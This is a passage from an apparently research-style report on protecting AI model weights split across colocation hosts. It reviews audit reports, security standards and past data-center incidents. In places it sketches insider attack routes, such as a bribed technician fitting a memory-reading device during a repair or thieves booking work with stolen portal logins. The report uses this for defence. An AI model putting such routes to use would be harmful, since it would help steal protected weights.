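Operators enforce most of their own rules, so tenants rely on outside auditors to check that staff follow them. Their findings usually come in a SOC 2 report, which an accounting firm writes under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Hosts also commission SOC 2 reports on themselves, and an AI company that split its model among three hosts would probably ask each for one.

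### Eighteen data centers in Germany

Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services* covers 18 of the company's sites in Frankfurt and Düsseldorf during 2023. Digital Realty marked it confidential, but ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has posted a copy.

Digital Realty's managers first wrote a description of the company's services and its controls, the procedures and equipment meant to ensure it keeps its promises to customers. They also signed a statement that these controls had worked all year. An audit firm, Schellman, then tested the controls by questioning staff, watching procedures and reading records.

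At each site, Schellman's auditors looked at the two-factor entry system, the badges, the visitor logs and the cameras. They sampled people who had received access during the year and checked that the right person had approved each request. They also sampled employees and contractors who had left and checked that Digital Realty had cancelled their access within one business day of being notified.

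If a sampled case fails a test, the auditor reports an exception. The auditor can still give a favorable overall opinion despite a few exceptions, and the company can respond to them in a part of the report that the auditor doesn't check. Schellman found no exceptions in its tests of physical access.

Digital Realty has a Type 2 report, which covers how its controls worked over a period. Telehouse (2026), another colocation operator, has a Type 1 report, which covers only the design of its controls on a single date, in this case 28 February 2026. A Type 1 report can show that an operator has an escort rule, but not whether its guards followed the rule in the months before.

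A SOC 2 report can also list controls that the customer has to carry out, such as keeping its list of authorised visitors up to date. *Practical Steps for Monitoring Subservice Organizations*, a guide from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, advises readers to look for these. Digital Realty states that it can keep its promises without any controls on the customer's side. That claim is weaker than it sounds, because the company's main promise about physical security is to maintain "commercially reasonable industry standards". The auditor measures the company against that promise and does not assess what a thief could do.

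### Approved access to every suite

The audit covers five services: space, physical security, power, cooling and fire protection. It explicitly excludes cross-connects and does not list remote hands. These are the two services that most often give operator staff a reason to handle tenants' cables and machines.

The tests of staff access also don't cover how many customers' suites one person can enter. Digital Realty's own site managers or engineers approve access for its employees and contractors. At least once a year, the company reviews which of them can enter customers' suites and removes access they don't need. Schellman confirmed that these reviews took place. But a technician whose job requires access to many suites would pass every test, even if three of those suites belonged to hosts of the same model.

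The company also keeps master keys, which only security, engineering and site management staff may use, and only in emergencies. Using one to bypass a card reader sets off an alert, but the people who investigate it also work for the site.

Digital Realty normally gives customers its access logs and camera footage only when an investigation requires it, though a customer can ask for access events to be included in its regular reports. A customer should probably ask, so it can compare the entries with its own repair tickets. Digital Realty keeps video for at least 90 days. If it deleted the footage at that point, a customer that found a strange device four months after a visit would have no recording of who installed it.

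### What a sample can catch

Auditors can reasonably use sampling to find sloppy habits, but it will probably miss a single corrupt employee. For example, if an operator issues 1,000 badges in a year and managers fail to approve 50 of them properly, an auditor who checks 25 badges has about a 73 percent chance of finding at least one bad case. If only one badge was improper, the chance is 2.5 percent. These numbers are invented, since Schellman chooses its sample sizes by professional judgment.

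A corrupt technician with a valid badge and a genuine repair ticket could fit a memory-reading device during the repair without leaving an improper record. Schellman acknowledges that people can circumvent controls and that an audit opinion about one year may not hold for the next.

The operator also chooses and pays its auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient, although a poor audit would damage the auditor's own reputation. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), add that traditional audits rely on snapshots while AI systems change constantly, and recommend automated real-time logging. These are reasons for caution, but they don't show how often auditors miss problems.

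### Three clean reports and one landlord

A hosting company that rents space in a data center depends on the colocation operator's locks and guards. Auditors call the operator a subservice organization. For its own SOC 2 report, the hosting company can either have the auditor test the operator's controls too (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method).

Schellman gives data center hosting companies as an example of suppliers that a report can carve out, and says companies do this when it would be hard to get the supplier's full cooperation. In *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a guide for companies preparing for an audit, Lorraine notes that the inclusive method is uncommon. This makes sense, because an operator with thousands of tenants can't take part in thousands of audits.

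The host must still disclose some information about the carved-out supplier. According to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, this includes the services the supplier performs and the types of controls the host expects it to have. A host can describe a service without naming the company that provides it. In an audit of the cloud company OVHcloud for 2025, the auditor refers only to "a subservice organization" for data center hosting and application development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, names Amazon Web Services as its host in its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report*. But Amazon might own or rent the building, so its name alone doesn't identify everyone with keys.

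Now suppose that hosts A, B and C each hold a share of a model, and that any two shares are enough to recover the weights. Each host sends the model's owner a Type 2 report with no exceptions:

| Host | Supplier in the host's report | Actual arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A | An unnamed "data center hosting provider" | A rents a cage from operator X |
| B | A cloud company | The cloud company rents its hall from X |
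| C | Hall Four LLC | Hall Four LLC is a subsidiary of X |

The audit reports on hosts A, B and C could all be accurate. Each auditor checked one host's passwords, staff and software. Nobody hired an auditor to compare the three, so nobody noticed that staff at X, the colocation operator, can physically reach all three hosts' servers. The same audit firm could even have written all three reports without noticing this, since each report covers one client.

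The owner could ask the hosts for their colocation operators' SOC 2 reports, but the hosts may not be free to share them. The terms attached to Equinix's *SOC 2 Report for Global Data Center Housing Services* forbid recipients from disclosing any part of it to a third party. The reports may not help much anyway, because they describe buildings and controls, not tenants. Digital Realty's report lists the street address of every site but doesn't identify the tenants.

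It would be more useful to ask each host for the street address of every server that holds its share, and for the name of each company whose employees can open the door. The owner could then sort the answers by operator. The owner would also need advance notice of moves, because a host could easily change buildings between reviews. Wolf and Company suggests reviewing suppliers at intervals based on risk, with some reviewed only every three years or at contract renewal.

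### Four standards compared

Operators also advertise that they meet ISO 27001, PCI DSS and NIST SP 800-53. These differ in how much they leave to the company.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, picks controls to address them and explains why it left others out. The standard's list of possible controls includes secure perimeters, entry checks, protected cabling, staff screening and rules for working in secure areas. An outside body then certifies the company. Schellman's certificate for Equinix covers remote hands and cross-connects, which are outside Digital Realty's SOC 2 audit. The certificate shows that Equinix has a system for managing these services, but certificates contain no test results, so it doesn't show what happened on any particular job.

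PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, is more specific. Companies must escort visitors in areas where they handle card data, and use cameras or entry systems to monitor who goes into sensitive areas. They must give employees access only when their jobs require it, and end that access immediately when they leave the company. The standard protects card data, so a host that held only model weights wouldn't have to follow it. The host could still benefit if the colocation operator applied the same rules to the whole building.

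NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls that US government agencies use and private companies can adopt. Some of its controls would help a split model considerably. One requires two people to approve sensitive actions, and NIST suggests rotating the pairs so that the same two don't always work together. Others restrict who can enter without an escort, or divide a system between separate racks, rooms or locations. However, a company can meet NIST's standard baselines without these controls.

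Digital Realty's SOC 2 report includes a table that matches the company's controls to NIST's moderate baseline. Schellman, the report's auditor, didn't audit this table. For the NIST control on physical access to transmission lines, the table lists general entry controls, such as badges and visitor logs. These keep strangers away from the cables but not the operator's own staff.

| Standard | Outsiders | One dishonest employee | The operator as a company |
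|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, as in Digital Realty's report | Tests entry, visitor and camera controls | Tests approvals, yearly reviews and removal of access | Doesn't test |
| ISO 27001 | Covers perimeters and entry | Covers screening and work in secure areas, if the company adopts those controls | Doesn't test |
| PCI DSS | Requires escorts and monitoring | Limits access by job | Doesn't test |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Covers entry, visitors and monitoring | Offers two-person approval and escorts | Offers supplier reviews and physical separation, if the tenant adopts them |

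The last column is nearly empty because these standards mostly require a company to control its own staff. If the operator's managers wanted a share, they could approve the technician's access, assign the job and then answer the auditor's questions. NIST's supplier reviews can at least raise the issue, since they cover matters such as foreign ownership of a supplier. But each tenant has to carry out its own review, which would cover only its own operator.

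### British advice on shared halls

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the successor to CPNI, is more direct about the limits of a landlord's security. CPNI's *The data hall* warns tenants that strangers may be able to get near their equipment in a shared hall. CPNI considers the tenant responsible for limiting who can reach its racks, however secure the building is.

CPNI suggests that tenants consider an entry system independent of the data center's own, locks that record each opening, cameras inside the racks, and tamper-evident seals on racks and cables. It also asks whether cooling and other building equipment could go outside the hall, so that fewer technicians need to enter. Moving the equipment is attractive because it removes a reason for access instead of supervising it.

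Another suggestion is that tenants stay anonymous by leaving their names off racks, rooms and uniforms, and labeling cables in code. If X's technicians didn't know which racks held the shares, a thief who bribed one of them would first have to find out. This wouldn't stop someone who could look up the tenants' names in the operator's ticketing system.

NPSA's separate advice about people defines an insider broadly, and includes employees, contractors, suppliers and customers who misuse legitimate access. *People risks for users* (2023) says tenants should seek assurance that the operator screens employees who may get access to critical assets. NPSA adds that monitoring should continue after hiring, because people's circumstances change.

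The companion guide for operators, NPSA's *People risks for owners* (2023), says that an operator may have few of its own employees on site. Contractors often do the guarding, cleaning and maintenance. They may have irregular incomes and less loyalty to the site, and operators may hire them in a hurry or keep renewing their contracts without screening them again. NPSA also warns that a contractor may work for competing organisations at the same time.

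Hosts with different operators could therefore still share a contractor, such as one that services the cooling at all three sites. The owner would need to treat that contractor as another operator when working out who can reach which hosts.

### RAND's five levels

General security standards leave the company to decide how dangerous a thief to prepare for. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND instead set out five security levels for AI, defined by the attackers that each level should be able to stop:

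| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Crime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

A technician who stole a share for money would fall under SL3, while an intelligence service that recruited the same technician and supplied a custom device would fall under SL4 or SL5. A building may be secure against the first but not the second, even though the same person opens the cage in both cases.

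RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a more practical guide, includes a rule that only authorised personnel may enter areas with sensitive data. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't exclude X's technicians, who are usually authorised because of their work.

### A vault inside the building

The most demanding proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the top security level and assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and colocation providers. It adds AI-specific requirements to NIST SP 800-53 and focuses on those that take years to prepare.

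The draft puts all systems that can access the protected weights inside "Red Zones", built to a version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete barrier. Each entrance needs a pair of interlocking doors, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Shielding blocks radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing, and racks that process the weights need their own shielding.

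The organisation assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level can enter a Red Zone unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone else, including a vendor, needs a continuous escort from someone at the highest level, and the organisation logs everything the visitor does. Screening for the highest level includes interviews with the candidate and their references, and the organisation repeats it every 13 months.

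This reverses the escort rules at Cologix and STACK, because the operator's technician would be the visitor. If all three hosts built one, a single technician at X could still enter all three, but only with each host's staff watching. But the host could not give X's technicians the highest sensitivity level, or two of them might be able to enter together without anyone from the host.

Even so, the draft doesn't rule out shared buildings, since a Red Zone can be in the same facility as an area with no network connection to protected information. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether systems that handle weights need a separate rack, room or building. They also leave open to what extent Red Zones in different locations must have separate power, cooling and fire suppression, which a colocation operator usually runs.

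Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private companies can't investigate job candidates as thoroughly as governments can, so protection against states may require government help. Under the draft, an organisation's own security chief would certify its Red Zones, and they ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

### Where secret sharing and SL5 conflict

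The draft is mainly for an AI company that uses its models internally, to develop and run systems on a network with no outside connections. Weights sit in a "Weight Enclave" within a single facility. To prevent theft, the enclave has a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. Transfers too large for that limit have to travel on encrypted drives.

A speed limit on outgoing data would make secret sharing nearly unusable between separate enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set a limit, but at 10 megabits per second, for example, a thief would need 74 days to send out an 8-terabyte share of a trillion-weight model. That would be excellent protection, but the servers in Yan and colleagues' test exchanged 659 gigabytes to produce a 16-token reply, which would take about six days at the same speed.

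Putting all three hosts in one enclave would remove the bottleneck, but it would also put them in one facility. An owner might skip the enclave because each share reveals nothing by itself, but this is safe only if nobody collects enough shares, and collecting them is easier when the hosts have the same landlord.

The SL5 draft is meant to make one site extremely hard to enter, so I think an owner who could afford SL5 would have less reason to use secret sharing, which splits the weights so that entering any one site is useless. The owner could still use parts of SL5 at each host, especially the escorts and sealed rooms, without the limit on outgoing data.

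The draft also requires every link between facilities to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the data. Requiring hosts to use different colocation operators would follow the same logic.

### The gap between existing standards and AI

Several organisations agree that ordinary data center standards don't fit AI well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveys widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and NIST SP 800-53, and concludes that they work for the environments they were designed for, but not for training frontier models. For example, they don't treat model weights as a distinct kind of critical asset, and outside classified sites they rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic leaks.

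The foundation recommends starting with NIST's baseline for high-impact systems and adding AI-specific requirements, as the SL5 draft does with the wider NIST catalogue. But it examined only training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and it acknowledges that other ownership arrangements and uses would complicate the analysis. A model split across several tenants of one operator would involve both a different ownership arrangement and a different use.

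The think tank IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. It found no security standard specifically for AI data centers at the time, and called for one that would start with current best practice and build up to protection against attacks by states. IAPS considers weaknesses especially urgent when several companies share responsibility for defending against them. This fits a shared building well, since each tenant protects its own servers while the operator protects the entrances. IAPS also thinks private companies will probably spend too little on security because they don't bear the full cost of a theft.

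NIST has started to work on this but has left physical access for later. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft includes insiders and risks between tenants among the main threats, but it covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its perimeter and its personnel to a separate effort. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, and a framework from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An SL3 standard may be the most relevant for ordinary hosts, because SL3 is the first level to deal with insiders and should cost far less than SL5.

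### The rule that Washington dropped

For a few months, US law seemed likely to set some requirements itself. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models' weights. Companies would generally have needed a licence to store such weights at a data center abroad, with exceptions for those based in the United States and certain allied countries. The rule also set security conditions for storing the weights, including the requirement for separate servers that Shah and Feldman describe.

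In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Shah and Feldman call the rule effectively dead, which seems fair.

The rule's location restrictions wouldn't have stopped hosts from sharing a landlord either. The restrictions depended mainly on the country and on where the companies involved were headquartered. Three American hosts in the same building in Virginia wouldn't have been exporting anything, regardless of who had physical access to their servers.

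## Recorded incidents: outages, intrusions and seizures at shared facilities

Incidents at shared data centers give some idea of what happens when a technician pulls the wrong cable or a hacker gets into the operator's own systems, which audits rarely show. But most of the well-documented incidents are disruptions, in which servers stop working and nobody reads what is on them. Someone stealing a model's weights needs the servers to keep running while they copy the part stored on each server unnoticed. An outage can therefore show how many tenants one person's actions affect, but not whether that person could have taken the tenants' secrets.

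### Two banks and a set of valves

On 14 October 2023 the cooling failed at a Singapore data center used by DBS and Citibank, and the heat shut down both banks' systems. According to the government's account in Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023), about 810,000 attempts to use the banks' digital services failed between 2:54 p.m. and 4:47 the next morning, and about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions didn't go through.

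The government didn't name the data center, but the news site Mothership (2023) identifies it as Equinix's. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, Equinix blamed a contractor who, during a planned upgrade, sent a signal that wrongly closed the valves on the chilled-water tanks. The outage also caused problems for WhatsApp, Instagram and other services in parts of Asia.

A cage does not protect against this kind of damage, because the cooling serves whole halls. The two banks had separate owners, engineers and backup sites, but one contractor's mistake stopped both. Nothing suggests that the contractor came any closer to reading the banks' data. Far more people can switch off a host's servers than can read their memory, so an owner who counted both groups together would greatly overstate the risk of theft.

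Outages encourage the hosts of a split model to keep backup copies of their shares, and other operators may be able to reach those copies. The backups may also fail when needed. DBS and Citibank both had backup data centers, but a network misconfiguration at DBS and connection problems at Citibank delayed their full recovery. The banks' annual tests hadn't revealed either fault.

### Three minutes at a patch panel

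Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects other companies' websites, had an outage on 15 April 2020 that began during routine work at one of its two core data centers. It had asked technicians to empty a cabinet of retired equipment, but the cabinet also contained a patch panel, a board where cables meet, which carried all of the site's links to Cloudflare's other data centers. Within three minutes, a technician had unplugged those cables too (Cloudflare, 2020). Customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard or change their settings for more than four hours.

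Cloudflare doesn't say who employed the technicians, so the operator's staff may not have made the mistake. But the incident shows that locks and badge readers help little once someone has permission to do a job. The instructions didn't identify which cables to leave alone, and an escort with the same instructions might also have missed the problem.

Cloudflare lost time working out which cables the technicians should reconnect, and afterwards decided to label its cables better. A tenant that can't easily identify its own cables would probably also fail to notice an extra one. CPNI's advice to label cables in code would still work, as long as the tenant's engineers can quickly look up the code.

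### The night shift at Flexential

A more serious outage hit Cloudflare on 2 November 2023, at a building near Hillsboro, Oregon, run by the colocation operator Flexential. Cloudflare used about a tenth of the building's capacity. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage*, by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince, 2023), describes how an electrical fault cut off both the utility power and the generators. The backup batteries should have lasted about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's equipment started failing after four. By 12:01 UTC every tenant in the building had lost power.

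Flexential employees told Cloudflare unofficially that three things had slowed the repair. Someone had to restart the generators by hand, and the door control system was offline because it had no battery backup. The night shift consisted of security guards and one technician who had been in the job for a week. Prince says Flexential hadn't confirmed this account.

If the account is right, this site couldn't have followed some of the rules that protect tenants from operator staff. There was no second technician to watch the first, so a two-person rule would have had to rely on a guard, and an electronic door log is of little use while the door system has no power. None of this means that anyone misbehaved that night, but an owner who asks about a host's building should also ask how many people work there overnight.

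Flexential also did not tell Cloudflare when it started its generators, almost three hours before the failure. Cloudflare first knew something was wrong when two of its routers went offline at 11:44, and Flexential's first message arrived 44 minutes later. If a technician opened a cabinet and left everything running, no outage would alert the tenant, so it would need its own sensors or cameras to find out.

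The recovery gave a thief another opportunity. Cloudflare believed that its servers had lost and regained power several times and didn't know what state they were in, so it rebuilt thousands of them. Each rebuild took between ten minutes and two hours. After such an outage, a host that keeps its disk keys elsewhere has to decide whether to release them for a whole site at once while customers wait. If someone had added a device during the confusion, staff might not look closely at one more restart.

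Prince also admits that some services meant to survive the loss of any one of Cloudflare's three data centers in the area relied on software that ran only in Flexential's building. Cloudflare had tested what would happen if the other two sites went down, but had never taken all of this one offline.

The owner of a split model could make a similar mistake. Three hosts might rent from three operators but all fetch their keys or random numbers from servers in the same building.

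### A management account in Finland

In 2018 a hacker read secrets from a running server that NordVPN rented from a provider in Finland. NordVPN hides its customers' locations by routing their internet traffic through its servers. The hacker got in through the remote management system, a separate controller that lets an administrator restart a server and use its console remotely.

NordVPN (2019) dates the breach of one of its servers to around 5 March 2018. The company says the provider had created an insecure management account without telling NordVPN, then quietly deleted it on 20 March. NordVPN learned of the breach on 13 April 2019 and destroyed the server the same day, but didn't inform the public until October, after the news had come out on Twitter.

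The provider, Creanova, gave Data Center Dynamics a different version. It said the hacker had created the extra accounts, its staff had removed them after the attack, and NordVPN knew about the management system but never asked Creanova to close it off. The public evidence doesn't settle who was right. Either way, Creanova seems to have found and dealt with signs of an intrusion but not told NordVPN for more than a year.

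The hacker took a TLS key, which a website uses to prove its identity. NordVPN says this key couldn't decrypt its customers' VPN traffic, and estimates that 50 to 200 customers used the server. But Kenneth White, a security expert quoted in Krebs on Security (2019), concluded from the leaked logs that the hacker had full administrative control. With that control, the hacker could probably also have copied any share of a model stored there.

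The provider owned the server and had access to its management system, so this wasn't a failure of ordinary colocation, where the tenant can set the management passwords itself. NordVPN later said it was moving to colocated servers. The case is more relevant to a host that rents whole machines from someone else. With such a host, the owner of a split model should treat the machines' provider as another operator, even if the provider has no key to the building.

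Someone also posted stolen keys from two other VPN companies, TorGuard and VikingVPN. The three companies may not have used the same Finnish provider, since TorGuard says its own breach happened in 2017 and involved a hosting reseller, which rents out space on other companies' servers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *VPN Hacks Highlight Extended Security Challenge*, TorGuard's chief executive, Benjamin Van Pelt, blamed a single reseller for all three breaches. He said the culprit was "someone with close access to this web host's internal system" and not an outside hacker.

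If Van Pelt is right, someone at or close to a middleman got into servers belonging to three rival companies, in more than one data center. That would be the closest known parallel to the threat facing a split model. But his account is hard to check, because TorGuard was suing NordVPN at the time and said the lawsuit prevented it from giving details.

### Two thousand customers' logins

To order remote-hands work for several hosts, an impostor would normally have to break into each host's account. A theft from the operator's own systems can provide many logins at once, and this seems to have happened at two of Asia's largest colocation operators.

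Hackers stole email addresses and passwords for the customer-support websites of two data center operators, GDS in Shanghai and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres in Singapore, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hackers Scored Corporate Giants' Logins for Data Centers* (2023). The stolen data listed about 2,000 customers, which Data Center Dynamics reported included Amazon, Apple, Alibaba and Tencent. The hackers logged in to at least five accounts, including one belonging to China's main platform for trading foreign exchange and debt.

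The security firm Resecurity had been following the hackers since September 2021 and described their activity in *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* (2023). The hackers probably got in through a weakness in helpdesk software, then used customers' logins to look up equipment, services and the people responsible for them. They checked whether tenants could order remote hands. They also took over an email account used for registering visitors and copied a list of the cameras inside the data centers. Data Center Dynamics puts the number of cameras at about 30,000, many with passwords such as "admin".

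With that access, a thief could have tried to book a technician, sign in an accomplice as a visitor and watch the job on camera, though nobody has reported that the hackers did any of this. GDS said its website handled only minor matters such as tickets and deliveries, and that staff typically confirmed requests offline. ST Telemedia denied that anyone had breached its portal, and described the logins as partial and outdated. Tencent said that data center operators had no access to data on its servers. Resecurity sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in making them sound alarming, but GDS acknowledged a breach.

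Offline confirmation would be the main remaining obstacle to a false order. The stolen records also included phone numbers and references to identity cards, which Resecurity thinks the operators used to verify customers. A caller with those details could easily have fooled a support worker who asked for them. Cologix's practice of calling back on a recorded number is safer, unless the thief can change the number in the records.

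Many passwords seem to have stayed valid for a long time. One operator forced its customers to change theirs in January 2023, about 16 months after Resecurity's first warning. Days later, the hackers offered the data for sale. Some tenants told Resecurity that no one had notified them.

One of the affected customers was an American data center company, and hackers obtained its staff's logins to another operator's portal. An operator can therefore also be a tenant, so a list of which hosts rent from whom may need to cover several levels.

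### Intruders in the operator's network

Hackers who get into an operator's office computers don't necessarily get into its tenants' servers. In September 2020, criminals attacked Equinix with ransomware, which locks up a company's data so they can demand payment, but Data Center Dynamics reports that the attack didn't affect customers. A similar attack on the operator CyrusOne in 2019 did affect customers, mostly at its New York data center.

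The services an operator sells probably affect how easily an attacker on its network can reach tenants' servers. An operator that provides only space and power has little reason to connect its network to those servers, but one that also runs private clouds or backups has to. Michael Montoya, then Equinix's security chief, said that some attackers break into operators to reach their customers, but he considered it "incredibly hard" to move from Equinix's network into a customer's. He had an obvious interest in saying so, though the result of the 2020 attack supports him.

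A more capable group may have broken into Digital Realty. Nextgov's *US agencies assessed Chinese telecom hackers likely hit data center and residential* (2025) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the company as potentially compromised by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking group known for breaking into telecom companies. The claim about Digital Realty comes from one anonymous person. The company didn't respond to requests for comment, and the article doesn't specify which systems the hackers might have entered or which tenants they might have affected.

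Eric Hanselman, an analyst quoted by Nextgov, thinks such access could let hackers monitor traffic that doesn't cross the open internet, such as data moving between a colocated server and a cloud. He suspects companies protect this traffic less carefully. Such monitoring would be much less of a threat to hosts that encrypt every delivery of shares and random numbers. An intruder who could issue badges or approve repair tickets would be more dangerous, but no public evidence indicates that Salt Typhoon could do this at Digital Realty.

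### When a government asks

A court or security agency can order an operator to open a cage, tap a cable or hand over a machine, and may forbid the operator from telling the tenant. Honest managers who worry about their reputation and oppose the order could still have to obey it, so the usual defence of the non-collusion assumption doesn't cover this case.

Seizing servers is a poor way to collect shares. Agents usually cut a machine's power before carrying it off, which leaves them with empty memory and encrypted drives, and the host notices immediately. In case of seizure, TorGuard keeps its most important key off its VPN servers, so that whoever takes one can't use it to impersonate the others. A seizure could still interrupt the model, even if the investigation is unrelated, because agents looking for a neighbor's machine in a shared cabinet might take the host's too.

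A secret order to install a tap or a memory-reading device would be a greater threat. If one operator houses all three hosts, the government needs to order only one company to cooperate, and none of the hosts has to know. With three operators in the same country, the government would have to involve more people, which makes a leak more likely, but it could still order all three to cooperate. Putting the hosts in countries that don't readily help each other would probably protect the weights better.

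Outsiders can also exploit access that companies build for governments. Nextgov reports that Salt Typhoon got into the systems that telecom companies use to answer official requests for records of people's communications. An operator that gave the authorities a permanent way to monitor its tenants would create a similar target.

A foreign government can gain a presence in a data center without a court order if companies it controls rent space there. According to ComplexDiscovery, a House committee found that China's state-owned telecom companies still had equipment in American data centers after US regulators took action against their telecom services between 2019 and 2022. China Mobile's American arm was listed in 27 facilities, and China Unicom had equipment and connections in about ten. Beijing disputes the committee's report.

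This evidence that Chinese state companies share buildings with American tenants is stronger than Shah and Feldman's. But it concerns telecom equipment, which companies have an ordinary reason to keep in data centers where networks connect, and having a rack in a building doesn't give a company access to other tenants' cages.

### Burglars, insiders and paid intruders

Burglars broke into a Chicago site run by C I Host four times between 2005 and 2007 and took servers worth tens of thousands of dollars, according to Data Center Dynamics. In December 2018 a customer of the Australian company Vocus complained that a door to the company's data center had been open and unlocked for months. These cases show that some operators fail at basic physical security, but burglars who want hardware to resell have no reason to keep it running or to look for matching shares.

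Deliberate theft by data center staff is much harder to find in the public record. *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021) draws on 27 years of incident reports collected by the Uptime Institute, a company that studies and certifies data centers. None of the outages in those reports was due to sabotage, though some of the many incidents attributed to human error could have involved unauthorized actions. Many of the physical security incidents were accidents or casual rule-breaking.

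That long record is reassuring about sabotage, but it has little bearing on theft, because a technician who copied a share without causing an outage wouldn't appear in a count of outages. The Uptime Institute's members call insiders one of their most vexing security concerns.

The remaining evidence about insiders is limited. It consists of Van Pelt's accusation against the reseller and Web Hosting Canada's claim that unauthorized activity by an unnamed outside service provider caused a long outage in August 2021. Neither case involved a colocation technician taking secrets from a tenant's running server, and no such case appears to be public.

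Companies also pay penetration testers to try to break in and report the weaknesses they find. Holly Grace Williams, who worked for the testing firm Secarma, told Data Center Dynamics that an attacker could rent space in a building to get inside, then plug cables into exposed ports in other tenants' cages. She didn't describe a test in which this attack had worked. She recommended narrow mesh and a sensor that raises the alarm when someone opens a rack while none of the tenant's staff are present.

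According to Ascierto and Traver, testers are common at the larger data centers, and tenants sometimes hire them without telling the site's managers. Ascierto and Traver don't report how often the testers succeed. They rate shared colocation sites as having a low ability to isolate risk because so many people have permission to enter. They also describe a demonstration in which the security firm Phobos Group used a factory-set password to log in to the controls for a widely used brand of cooling equipment. An intruder could have used that access to change the temperature, with results like those in Singapore, but not to read the memory of tenants' servers.

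Public tests don't seem to have measured how many hosts' servers one technician could tamper with before anyone noticed, which is what the owner of a model split across hosts most needs to know. An owner could arrange such a test with the consent of the hosts and the operator. A tester with an ordinary technician's badge would try to attach a harmless device to a server at each host, and the owner would record which hosts raised the alarm.

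A few clean results wouldn't prove much. If a tester had a 26 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, ten attempts would still all fail about 5 percent of the time. The operator's managers might also warn the staff that a test was coming.

### What the lack of reports is worth

No theft of a model's weights through a colocation operator is publicly known as of December 2026. The way that past incidents came to light suggests how much weight to put on this:

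| Incident | Who had access | Tenants affected | What failed | How tenants found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, 2020 | A technician emptying a cabinet | One | Instructions and labels | Connections failed at once |
| Equinix in Singapore, 2023 | A contractor upgrading a system | Two banks and several online services | Control over the contractor's work | Systems shut down |
| Flexential, 2023 | The operator's staff | Everyone in the building | Backup power, and probably staffing | Cloudflare's routers went offline |
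| NordVPN, 2018 | A hacker using remote management | One known at this provider | A management account or an open port | Someone told NordVPN 13 months later |
| GDS and ST Telemedia, 2021–2023 | Hackers with customers' logins | About 2,000 on the lists, at least five accounts entered | Helpdesk software and old passwords | Warnings from Resecurity or the operators, or not at all |
| Digital Realty, reported in 2025 | Possibly Salt Typhoon | Unknown | Unknown | No public notice to tenants |

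Tenants noticed the outages almost immediately because their own systems stopped working. When intruders were after information, tenants depended on someone else to tell them about the intrusion, which could take more than a year. A careful technician with a memory-reading device would be even harder to notice than the NordVPN hacker, because the keys stolen from NordVPN were later leaked publicly.

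Companies may also avoid looking for intrusions. Nextgov reports that outside lawyers told security staff at two major American telecom companies not to look for signs of the hacking group Salt Typhoon. Official lists of the group's victims differed between agencies, and the Trump administration dismissed the government board investigating the attacks before it finished. A colocation operator with thousands of tenants has similar reasons to keep quiet, since admitting that one technician had opened several cages could alarm every tenant.

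Splitting the weights among hosts may make each host less likely to report a suspected theft. Because one share reveals nothing on its own, a host that suspects its share was stolen might not tell the owner, and the other hosts might do the same. The owner should therefore require every host to report unexplained access promptly, so that all of them can refresh their shares before a thief collects enough to reconstruct the weights.

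A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no theft has occurred if victims rarely notice or publish thefts. Suppose an owner initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone has stolen a model through a colocation operator. If victims would notice 90 percent of such thefts and publish 90 percent of those they noticed, 81 percent would become public, and hearing of none should lower the owner's estimate to about 2 percent. If victims would notice only 20 percent and publish half of those, 10 percent would become public, and the estimate should fall only to about 9 percent.

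The numbers are invented, but a lack of reports lowers the estimate in both cases, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a sign of a cover-up. Theft by operator staff may be rare because most technicians are honest and the equipment is hard to use. Staff have also had little opportunity to steal secret shares of a frontier model, since no company is known to serve one that way. Thieves may also have found it easier to hack an AI company than to bribe staff at the facility that houses its servers.

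## Laboratory attacks on running servers, and defences against someone with physical access

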